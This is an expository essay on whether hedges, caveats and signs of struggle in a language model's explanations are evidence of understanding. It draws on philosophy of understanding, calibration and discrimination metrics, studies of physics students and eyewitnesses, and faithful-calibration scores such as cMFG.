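# Do hedges, caveats and visible struggle in a language model's explanation show that it understands?

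## Understanding, calibration and signs of doubt

People routinely ask language models to explain things like a diagnosis, a contract clause or an error in code, and many of the explanations include signs of doubt. A model may write that something is "probably" the cause, that its account breaks down at some point, or that it could not solve the problem. When a person writes this way, readers tend to take it as a sign that the person has thought the matter through. Whether the same wording from a language model deserves the same credit depends partly on how models come to produce it and partly on what understanding is.

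Take two invented answers to the question of why the sea rises and falls.

> The Moon's gravity pulls on the ocean and raises a bulge of water on the side of the Earth facing the Moon. As the Earth turns, each coast passes through the bulge, and the water there rises, then falls.

> The Moon's gravity probably raises a bulge of water on the side of the Earth that faces it, and the turning Earth carries each coast through the bulge. But that would give one high tide a day, and most coasts have two. I don't know where the second one comes from.

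Neither answer explains that the Moon pulls the Earth as a whole more strongly than it pulls the water on the far side, and that the difference leaves a second bulge there. Only the second answer shows that something is missing. Its writer may understand tides better, since noticing the problem normally means working out what the explanation predicts and comparing that with what happens on a beach. But the puzzle of the second high tide appears in a great many textbooks, and a writer who had read enough of them could reproduce the objection without working it out. The writer of the fluent answer may also know about the far-side bulge and have left it out to be brief.

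In the doubtful answer, "probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Researchers also call this an epistemic marker. The remark about two tides is a caveat, a statement that an explanation may fail or does not apply at some point. It is a specific caveat because it identifies that point, whereas "this answer may contain errors" is a general caveat that covers the whole answer. "I don't know where the second one comes from" is an admitted failure, a statement that the explainer did not solve the problem or does not know. If the author had written "so there is one high tide a day, wait, that doesn't work", the "wait" would be a sign of struggle, which is wording that shows hesitation, backtracking or a second attempt.

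### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability, called the token probability, to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

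Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of mostly human writing, which includes hedges and apologies. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example responses to the kinds of requests users make. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

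Before they answer, reasoning models write out their working at length in a reasoning trace. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, treat a response as a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a number for the model's confidence in the answer. The model generates that number token by token, like the rest of the response.

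Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree, by reading the token probabilities, or by examining the network's internal activations, the values it computes while it processes text. An estimate from any of these methods is called the model's intrinsic confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that confidence from token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence a model puts into words, so the two can differ. Faithful calibration is agreement between a model's intrinsic confidence and the confidence its words express, whether or not the model is right. Measuring it requires a score for decisiveness, which is how certain a sentence sounds to a reader on a scale from 0 to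 1.

### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers have long separated knowing a fact from understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but we would expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how the Moon's gravity produces them.

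On Alison Hills's account of understanding why, this person still lacks control over the reasons. In Hills's moral example, a person can accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. Someone who understands can use that connection to draw further inferences. Similarly, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

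Understanding in this sense is a grasp of a subject that lets someone answer new questions about it, apply it to new cases and say what would change if the facts changed. One could test whoever wrote the two tide answers by asking what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. The tides it raises would shrink to about an eighth of their size, because they depend on the difference in the Moon's pull across the Earth, which falls with the cube of the distance. Reciting either answer would not be enough to work this out. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that the abilities in question are nothing special, since ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. Their objection is about which abilities understanding requires, and a test does not have to settle that.

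Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn the idea into an exam that a person or a machine could take. They describe a subject as a set of questions, with a probability of drawing each one and a rule that scores every answer between 0 and 1. A ridiculous answer scores 0. An agent understands the subject if its average score reaches a pass mark, say 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer is negligible, say below one in a thousand. The agent may answer "I don't know", and the score for that depends on the question. It scores very little, perhaps nothing, when the question is 1 + 1, but it scores high when the question is whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The doubtful tide answer would probably not get much credit for admitting ignorance, since the far-side bulge is standard material.

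The examination is expensive. Even if a model gives 1,000 answers and none is ridiculous, its true rate of ridiculous answers could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest around 10,000 questions to settle that condition. At ten dollars per answer, marking them would cost about $100,000. This is probably a large part of why readers rely instead on how an explanation sounds.

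Leyton-Brown and Shoham do give explanations some credit. If an agent states its procedure for multiplying numbers, the procedure can stand in for a vast number of multiplication questions. But they assume that the agent really used the procedure and would reliably apply it again, and they exclude strings of words that merely purport to explain. With a language model, that assumption is in doubt. In 2024 they concluded that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain. That conclusion concerned much weaker systems than today's, but their test does not depend on it.

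The test does not involve any feeling. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the sense of understanding, the feeling that an explanation makes sense, is a kind of confidence that overconfidence and hindsight help to produce. Alchemists surely had it, and Galen must have had it when he traced melancholy to black bile. Darwin found natural selection deeply satisfying, and he was right. Trout's point is that the feeling sometimes accompanies a good explanation, but bad explanations can produce it too, and good ones can fail to. A reader's feeling that a tide finally makes sense is therefore poor evidence about the tide and worse evidence about whoever wrote the explanation.

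### Calibration and discrimination

Factual calibration is different from understanding a subject. It describes how closely an explainer's stated confidence has matched how often its claims were true. In Steyvers and Peters's example, someone who reports 75% confidence over a series of answers is ideally calibrated if 75% of them are right.

Suppose an explainer makes ten claims, five with 80% confidence and five with 40%. Four of the 80% claims and two of the 40% claims turn out to be true. The explainer is perfectly calibrated, because each confidence level equals the share of claims at that level that are true. Its confidence is also higher, on average, for true claims than for false ones. This is a separate property called discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity in psychology. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly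 chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six true claims and four false ones here form 24 pairs. The true claim has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

Two other measures are common. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of claims with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better for both, but the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

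Suppose a man who knows nothing about tides answers ten questions about them, each with five options. He picks at random and states 20% confidence every time, the base rate for a random pick. He gets two right, as expected, so his calibration is perfect. An oceanographer answers the same questions and gets eight right. None of her answers is ridiculous, but she is overconfident, stating 99% confidence on the eight she gets right and 95% on the two she misses.

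| | Right out of ten | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer with 80% and 40% claims | 6 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Guesser | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident oceanographer | 8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The guesser is better calibrated than the oceanographer, and he even gets a better Brier score, because he is nearly always wrong and states a suitably low confidence. Yet he would fail any sensible examination on tides that she would pass, so good calibration neither requires understanding nor necessarily follows from it.

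Her fault is also much easier to repair. A reader who found out that her 99% means "right" and her 95% means "wrong" could relabel the numbers and rely on them. Relabelling can't help with the guesser, who gives every answer the same number. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads the user to misread a confidence score, while zero sensitivity means the score contains no information about whether the answer is right.

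Current models show this separation in practice. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged scientific hypotheses given evidence. They ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate of 0.5. These models were underconfident, whereas the oceanographer was overconfident. The same work also decomposed the Brier score to see what carries over into an unfamiliar field. The model's calibration carried over but its discrimination did not, so it was much like the guesser in the thought experiment, with a sensible scale of probabilities but without the knowledge to rank the hypotheses.

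Training can improve a model's calibration without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term penalises misplaced confidence. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. The model had started out giving one of a few high confidence values for nearly every answer, right or wrong, and it met the calibration target on average by changing how often it used each value. The problem seems fixable, because both calibration and discrimination improved when Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on confidence targets computed from its own successes and failures, and then ran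 the reinforcement learning.

A low calibration error can also hide large differences between signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, an internal signal and a signal from behavioural consensus. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the component of the Brier score that reflects how well a signal sorts likely successes from likely failures.

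High discrimination doesn't prove that a model inspects its own answers either. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) builds an estimator that uses only the question's difficulty and ignores the answer, and finds that it can score well on both calibration and discrimination. A model that hedged on every notoriously hard topic could score well in the same way without checking what it had just written.

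### Two inferences from a hedge

In the tide answer, "probably" qualifies the claim that the Moon's gravity raises the near-side bulge. A reader who takes the word at face value should believe that claim a little less than they would without the hedge. Hedges can also raise the reader's confidence in the explainer, but that inference needs more evidence. If, over many claims, the explainer hedges the weak ones and states the strong ones flatly, it can evidently tell them apart, and the reader has some reason to trust its flat statements more.

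By that standard, the tide answer is mixed. "Probably" weakens a claim that is well established, while the caveat identifies the real flaw. The admission at the end is evidence both against and for understanding, because it shows that the author cannot explain half of the high tides but has noticed the gap.

Readers easily confuse the two inferences. They may like an author for hedging and, perversely, believe the hedged claim more firmly than a plain one. Most readers also have trouble judging whether the hedges are on the weak claims, because they would need to know which claims are weak, and a reader who knows that has less need of the explanation.

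### The argument under test

The case for treating doubt as evidence of understanding rests on three premises:

1. Whoever understands a subject knows the limits of that understanding.
2. Whoever knows those limits states them.
3. Whoever does not understand the subject rarely produces such statements.

None of them has to hold without exception. If each holds for the most part, caveats and admissions of failure are decent evidence.

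Philosophers disagree about whether people who understand something also know the limits of their understanding. Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Pritchard makes the weaker claim that a person who understands has supporting grounds she can find by reflection. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, replies that understanding requires an accurate, reliably acquired picture of how things depend on one another, and that reflection cannot check either the accuracy or the reliability. For example, a homeowner cannot tell by introspection whether faulty wiring burned down his house. Psychological research gives Grimm some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frank Keil's finding that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly mistaken, and *The Illusion of Depth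 of Understanding* argues that scientists too overestimate the depth and coherence of their understanding.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that one could treat the limits of an agent's own knowledge as a separate subject, with questions about things the agent has no means of knowing, such as events after its training data ended. An agent could then pass an examination on tides and still fail one on the limits of its knowledge of tides. How often people or models that pass one also pass the other is an empirical question.

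It is possible to know a limit without stating it. Grimm describes experiments in which infants of 7 to 10 months see a bean bag fly out from behind a screen, and look longer if the screen is then removed to show that nobody is there. They seem to grasp that somebody must have thrown the bag, though they cannot yet state anything. Adults leave limits out to save space or to look competent. Steyvers and Peters describe an apparent tendency of language models not to express uncertainty, and suggest that training on human preferences may be responsible, because the people who supply those preferences tend to favour answers that express no doubt.

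The argument depends most on the claim that ignorance rarely produces such statements, and here a language model differs most from a person. People find it hard to fake a good, specific caveat. Someone who thinks the Moon raises only one tidal bulge, for example, does not usually see that the number of tides each day refutes the idea. But pretraining text already contains physics teachers' caveats, puzzled forum posts and apologies from students who gave up, and these may be no harder for a model to reproduce than the explanations they accompany. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's statement of confidence is simply more generated text, and that training taught the model how people talk when they are sure or unsure, but not how their claims turned out. This seems correct as a description of what pretraining directly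 teaches, but it goes too far as a limit on what models can do. Wang and colleagues trained a model's stated confidence on its own record of right and wrong answers, and the confidence became more informative.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign should change a reader's belief in a hypothesis. It is how often the sign appears when the hypothesis is true, divided by how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specific caveat is included by 60% of explainers who understand a subject and 20% of those who do not. The ratio is 3. Among 200 explainers, half of whom understand, 80 include the caveat, and 60 of those 80 understand. A reader who first put the chance that an explainer understands at 50% should therefore raise it to 75% on seeing the caveat. A more sceptical reader who started at 10% should raise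 it only to 25%. If the caveat is missing, the first reader should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%, because only 40 of the 120 explainers who leave it out understand.

Now suppose that training leads both groups to include a caveat 60% of the time. Half of the 120 caveats then come from explainers who understand, so a reader who sees one still has a 50% chance of being right that its writer understands. The explainers who understand write the same caveats as before, but these are no longer evidence of understanding because the other group now writes them just as often.

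Training that suppresses caveats can instead make a missing caveat weaker evidence. If it cuts the rates to 30% and 10%, the ratio is still 3, and a caveat still raises the reader's confidence that the explainer understands from 50% to 75%. But a missing caveat now lowers it only to about 44%, since most explainers in both groups leave caveats out.

General caveats are the easiest to add to every answer, whether or not the model understands the subject. If a developer makes every answer end with a warning that it may contain mistakes, the warning is equally likely with or without understanding, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A specific caveat remains evidence of understanding for longer, because the writer has to name the right point. How much longer depends on whether the training text already contains that point, as it certainly does for the second high tide.

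## Do people who admit difficulty understand more?

The likelihood ratio of 3 for the tide caveat came from invented figures. Real figures exist for people, and some of the most informative come from eight students learning physics.

### Students who say they are lost

For *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues paid students who had not taken college physics to work through chapters of a standard mechanics textbook over several weeks. After reading the chapter on Newton's laws and answering questions about it, the students studied three worked examples about an inclined plane, a pulley and a block hanging from strings. They talked aloud while they studied, and the researchers recorded what they said about each line. The students then solved 19 problems, 12 closely modelled on the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter.

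The researchers divided the students by score into four good solvers, who averaged 82%, and four poor solvers, who averaged 46%. They counted the remarks in the recordings that showed a student had not understood a line, such as a question about why a term was negative. The good solvers made 9.3 of these remarks per example and the poor solvers made 1.1. The poor solvers presumably had more to be confused about, but they said or implied that they understood in 85% of their remarks about their own comprehension.

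Part of this gap reflects how much the students talked. The good solvers made about 51 statements per example and the poor solvers about 18. Admissions of confusion make up 18% of the good solvers' statements and 6% of the poor solvers', so adjusting for the amount of talk reduces the ratio from more than eight to about three. That correction may be too harsh, because the good solvers were not simply more talkative people. The two groups talked about the same amount when they were solving problems.

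Good and poor solvers also got lost in different places. The hanging-block example tells the reader to treat the knot where the three strings meet as "the body". The whole solution depends on this step, because the forces add up to zero at the knot. Three of the four good solvers said they were lost there, and none of the poor solvers did. The poor solvers admitted trouble only at equations, and often vaguely, as in "Well, what should you do here?" A good solver wondered whether there would be acceleration due to gravity, which is a question a student can answer. Good solvers went on to an explanation after 85% of their admissions of difficulty, compared with 60% for poor solvers.

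When they made these remarks, the good solvers did not yet know more than the poor solvers, at least judging by what they could state. Chi and colleagues had broken Newton's three laws into 12 components, and both groups had stated 5.5 of them on average before they saw the examples. While explaining the examples to themselves, the good solvers brought in 3 components they had not mentioned before, and the poor solvers brought in 0.25. Admitting difficulty therefore predicted that a student would come to understand, rather than showing that the student already did. The admission alone was not enough, since a student who asks why a term is negative learns nothing without looking for the answer.

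Eight people is a very small sample, and the difference in admissions (t = 2.32 with 6 degrees of freedom) is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test. No poor solver stumbled at the knot, so the likelihood ratio for stumbling there has no finite value. If one had, the ratio would have been 3. One of the good solvers explained less than the other three on the examples and did much of his or her explaining later, while solving problems, so a listener who judged by the first session would have underrated that student.

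Later work supports the general picture. Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) cite two further studies in which students who explained material to themselves in particular ways did better on related problems. To test whether these habits cause the learning, they taught successful students' strategies to some of a group of 24 novice programmers. The trained students improved more than the others. But the training combined strategies for explaining with strategies for checking one's own comprehension, so we cannot tell from this study what saying "I don't follow this" contributes by itself.

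### Ratings before and after an explanation

Chi's poor solvers seem not to have noticed that they were lost. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how common this is, in the work that named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

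The ratings fell. People had overestimated how well they understood the devices, and they overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate when judging their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts. People can usually tell whether they know the capital of Peru, because a name either comes to mind or it doesn't. Someone who half understands a zipper gets no such clear sign of what they are missing.

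This is a problem for the premise that people who understand a subject know the limits of their understanding, or at least for any hope that people in general know theirs. It also means the timing of an admission matters. A person who says "I know how that works" before trying to explain it has given very little evidence that they do. A caveat partway through an explanation is more informative, because trying to explain something tends to expose the gaps in a person's understanding.

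Failing to explain one device can lower people's ratings of how well they understand others. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device, so the original effect held up, but they also fell for the five unexplained devices (t(239) = −10.53, against −4.62 for the explained one). The larger figure partly reflects averaging over five ratings, which reduces noise, and Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that ratings for the unexplained devices fell further. Failing to explain a zipper teaches people nothing about speedometers, so a lower rating does not necessarily mean that they have found a specific gap in their knowledge.

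Some of the drop in ratings could come from asking twice, since people often give higher ratings the first time. To account for this, Meyers and colleagues ran two more experiments with a comparison group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Again, after trying to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, people reported knowing less about others, such as how snow forms. At least part of what looks like discovering a particular gap is therefore a general loss of confidence. A listener who hears "I suppose I don't really understand these things" after a failed explanation should treat it as a general caveat, whereas "I can't see what holds the teeth together once the slider has gone past" identifies a specific gap.

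Other factors also distort self-ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "how does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions, so people may rate themselves highly because they know how to use the thing. Other people's knowledge also raises the ratings. Brown University (2016) describes experiments in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, whether the phenomenon was supposedly simple or complex. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that information people could easily look up has a similar effect.

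Even on familiar subjects, far more people can claim to understand than show it when tested. In the international survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% then chose the accepted definition and explanation from three options for each.

Finding a gap in their understanding also doesn't necessarily change what people believe. A well-known 2013 study by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy works. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered attempts to repeat this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects reached significance. The original finding that people rate their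 understanding lower after trying to explain something has replicated much better than its supposed effect on political positions.

### Pauses, fillers and rising pitch

Speakers show doubt without being asked to rate it. Much of the research on this concerns the feeling of knowing, the sense that you would recognise an answer you can't recall. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions, rate how likely they are to recognise each answer they missed, and then take a multiple-choice test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) summarise the standard finding that the feeling predicts later recognition with intermediate accuracy, for material including nonsense syllables, famous names and capital cities.

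Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, explains why the feeling of knowing is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On his account, people judge whether they know an answer by how much partial information comes to mind, not by checking whether the answer is in memory, so the feeling is as accurate as that information. Someone trying to remember the capital of Australia might immediately think of a harbour, an opera house and the letter S. He will feel very close to the answer, but these fragments belong to Sydney, and the capital is Canberra. For most questions the fragments belong to the right answer, so the feeling is usually somewhat useful.

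Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark (1993) studied whether people's feeling of knowing an answer shows in how they talk. They asked people factual questions in conversation and later had them rate that feeling for each question. When the feeling was weak, people took longer to answer, raised their pitch as if asking a question, and added more words such as "uh" and "I guess". But people who said "I don't know" took longer to say it when they felt they nearly had the answer than when they had no sense of it.

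Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, found that listeners pick up on these cues. Listeners who heard recorded replies thought a speaker was less likely to know an answer if it came after a pause or with rising pitch. But they thought a speaker who paused before saying "I don't know" knew more than one who said it quickly.

That second result comes closest in this literature to supporting the idea that visible struggle shows understanding. A person who tries and then gives up probably knows more of the answer than a person who gives up at once. But listeners are judging the speaker's feeling of knowing, which is only a moderately good guide to what the speaker knows. The man who had the opera house in mind would hesitate convincingly before saying he couldn't remember, and then wrongly choose Sydney on the multiple-choice test. The questions in these experiments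 also had one-word answers, and nobody had to explain anything.

### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

Listeners at first find a hesitant speaker less credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, studied what happens when listeners later find an error. In their second experiment, as described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one with some uncertainty. People believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they believed the uncertain witness more.

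Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, so counting errors cannot explain the reversal. The confident witness had shown that her confidence was no guide to her accuracy. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again found, in two more experiments with opposing witnesses, that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People rely on confidence when they have nothing else to go on, and switch to how well confidence matches accuracy once they can see it. The 2007 participants were college students judging invented cases, and a jury that hears the same testimony over several days might not track that match as carefully.

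These experiments measure what listeners believe. Psychologists have changed their minds about whether real witnesses who express doubt are in fact more often wrong. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) reported the sceptical view of the time, citing a review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between an eyewitness's confidence and accuracy. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, John Wixted and Gary Wells later concluded that confidence is informative when a witness first makes an identification. By the trial, repeated identifications and coaching may have inflated it.

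Wixted and Wells (2017) count 349 wrongful convictions in the United States that DNA tests had overturned since 1989, and mistaken eyewitnesses played a role in over 70% of them. Most of those witnesses were sincere. Someone who says "I think it might be number four" at the police station can say "that's him" in court a year later without lying, and the jury never hears about the earlier doubt. A polished account loses its signs of doubt in the same way, so we can infer little from their absence about whether the speaker had doubts to begin with.

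### What keeps the signs informative

A sign of doubt is good evidence of understanding only if people who do not understand find it hard or unrewarding to produce. A quick, correct answer is physically hard to fake because searching memory takes time. A pause is easy to fake, but people seldom have a motive to do so, since pausing before an answer makes them look less knowledgeable.

Hesitation is less involuntary than it seems. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that speakers use words such as "uh" and "um" to comment on their own performance, including delays and repairs. On this view, saying "um" is more like saying "bear with me" than like stammering. Speakers may not control the delay, but they choose the word that announces it. Writers have more control because they can delete every false start before anyone sees it, so a "wait" in a finished letter is there because the writer left it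 in.

The other protection is social, and the witness experiments suggest how it works. Suppose a speaker loses an amount *c* in standing by hedging a claim. If listeners later find the claim false, she loses *L* more for having stated it flatly than for having hedged it. Let *q* be the chance that the claim is false and *p* the chance that listeners check it. Hedging then pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

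Suppose a speaker loses *c* = 1 in reputation by hedging and *L* = 10 if she is caught in a confident error, and listeners check each claim with probability *p* = 0.5. Hedging then benefits her only for claims with more than a 20% chance of being false. Even a speaker who cares only about her reputation will therefore hedge her weak claims and state her strong ones flatly, which makes her hedges informative. If listeners check only one claim in ten, the threshold rises to 100% and she never gains by hedging. Tenney and colleagues' participants preferred the confident witness before the error came out, which corresponds to *c*, and penalised her more heavily afterwards, which corresponds to *L*.

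The arithmetic depends on the speaker knowing how shaky her claims are, which experience does not guarantee. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) asked lawyers to predict whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. They were overconfident, even though lawyers eventually learn how their cases end and clients have good reason to remember a confident promise. Lawyers with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration either. A caveat given on request may therefore be sensible and still have no effect on how sure its author is.

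### Modesty, self-protection and nerves

People sometimes say "I don't know" for reasons other than ignorance. Beach and Metzger (1997), in *Claiming insufficient knowledge*, describe how speakers in ordinary conversation use the phrase to stay neutral in a disagreement or to put off an invitation. A colleague who answers "I don't know, maybe" when someone proposes a plan may know exactly what is wrong with it but want to avoid an argument.

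False modesty misleads listeners in a similar way. In some groups a speaker gains standing by playing down what she knows, so *c* is negative and she benefits from hedging even claims she is certain of. A strong student may tell her classmates that she is hopeless at physics because modesty is expected among them. Another student who says the same thing may really be hopeless, so a classmate deciding whom to ask for help can't tell the two apart by what they say about themselves.

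Defensive hedging comes from a very large *L*. If a surgeon expects a lawsuit over any confident statement that proves wrong, *L* might be 200 instead of 10, and the threshold falls from 20% to 1%. He will then hedge nearly everything he tells a patient, from a doubtful prognosis to a routine healing time. The patient cannot tell from his wording which of the two to worry about, although the surgeon knows.

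An anxious expert with ordinary incentives can still hedge too much because she overestimates *q*, her chance of being wrong. She treats a 2% chance of error as if it were 30% and attaches "probably" to results she has checked twice. Judged only by how often she admits doubt, she seems to be struggling with the subject. Giving her a new problem would be a better test of her understanding. Unlike a stranger reading a single report, a longtime colleague can also make allowances, because he knows how rarely her doubtful claims have turned out to be wrong and can notice when she sounds more worried than usual.

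## Do a model's hedging words match its own confidence?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question twenty times and compare how sure its wording sounds with how stable its answers are. This is quicker than learning how much to trust an anxious expert's "probably", which may take a colleague years because he has to wait and see how her doubtful claims turn out.

A reader might use a hedge to judge both the claim and the model explaining it. Comparing the model's hedges with its own confidence matters for both judgments, but doesn't test whether its answers are true.

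### From a sentence to a score

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the usual measure of whether a model's hedging matches its confidence, and tried it on proprietary models and two sets of short factual questions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the measure and applied it much more widely.

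Suppose a user asks when a local bridge opened, and a model replies, "The bridge definitely opened in 1932." The scoring then goes as follows:

1. An evaluator, which is itself a language model, extracts the bare claim that the bridge opened in 1932.
2. The researchers have the first model answer the question again, say ten times. The evaluator gives each new answer 0 if it agrees with the claim, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it settles nothing either way.
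3. Intrinsic confidence, *C*, is 1 minus the average of those scores. If four of the ten answers name another year and six repeat 1932, *C* is 0.6.
4. The evaluator reads the original wording and scores its decisiveness, *D*. Say that "definitely" earns 0.95.

The faithfulness of the claim is

*F* = 1 − |*D* − *C*|,

which here is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If the model had written "probably", with a decisiveness of 0.7, *F* would have been 0.9. When a response makes several claims, the gaps are averaged. Liu and colleagues take 20 new answers, since going beyond that improves the estimate very little.

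The score does not depend on the year the bridge actually opened. If the true date is 1935, "probably 1932" still scores 0.9. Because *C* measures repetition, a model that gives the same wrong year every time counts as fully confident, so "definitely" would score 0.95 and "probably" only 0.7. This is right for a formula that measures only whether the words match the model's own confidence. But it means that a model could wrongly describe the tides as having a single bulge, twenty times out of twenty and without hedging, and still be perfectly faithful.

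### How certain "probably" sounds

The decisiveness scores have to match how people hear hedges, and for this researchers rely on a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider of the probabilities that people attach to common phrases. Two of the *MetaFaith* researchers, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared that survey with the evaluator's average scores for sentences containing the same phrases. These are some of them:

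| Hedge | Evaluator's average | Median human rating | Middle half of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |
| we believe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| probably | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 |
| about even | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |
| probably not | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 |
| unlikely | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 |
| almost no chance | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |

The averages agree well, but scores for single sentences are noisier. When Liu and colleagues put hedges from the survey into 300 model answers, the evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.665 with the human ratings, which accounts for a little under half of the variation. With the scoring instructions from the original 2024 work, the correlation on the same test was only 0.210. People also disagree, and only half of them put "we believe" between 0.65 and 0.85, so a faithfulness gap of 0.1 on one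 sentence means very little.

### Averaging across confidence levels

A plain average of *F* can be misleadingly high for a model that never hedges. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 in each of 90 answers and 0.15 in each of another 10, and states all 100 flatly, so that *D* is always 1. Its *F* is 0.95 for each answer in the first group and 0.15 for each in the second, which averages to 0.87. The average is high even though the model gave no warning about the ten answers it was unsure of.

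Yona and colleagues' remedy is a score called cMFG, where the "c" stands for "conditional" on confidence. They sort the responses into ten equal bands of confidence, average *F* within each band and then give every band the same weight. With only two bands, the score of the model in the example would drop from 0.87 to 0.55. The calculation leaves out responses in which the model declines to answer, so it doesn't measure whether admissions of failure are faithful.

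Liu and Cohan say that a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence has a cMFG score of 0.5. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, if its confidence values cover the whole range. But a model that puts "probably" in front of every claim would score 0.71, and one that calls every claim "about even" would score 0.75, because a middling word is never very far from any confidence level. Neither model's hedges would help a reader tell which claims to doubt. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence, and it helps to know whether the hedges vary.

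### What prompting changes

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets in subjects including general knowledge, mathematics and science. The models included GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and open models of various sizes, all now well behind the frontier. Without special instructions, the models' wording matched their own confidence poorly, mostly because they stated unstable answers assertively. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty helped only slightly. More elaborate prompts, such as those with worked examples of good hedging, helped somewhat more.

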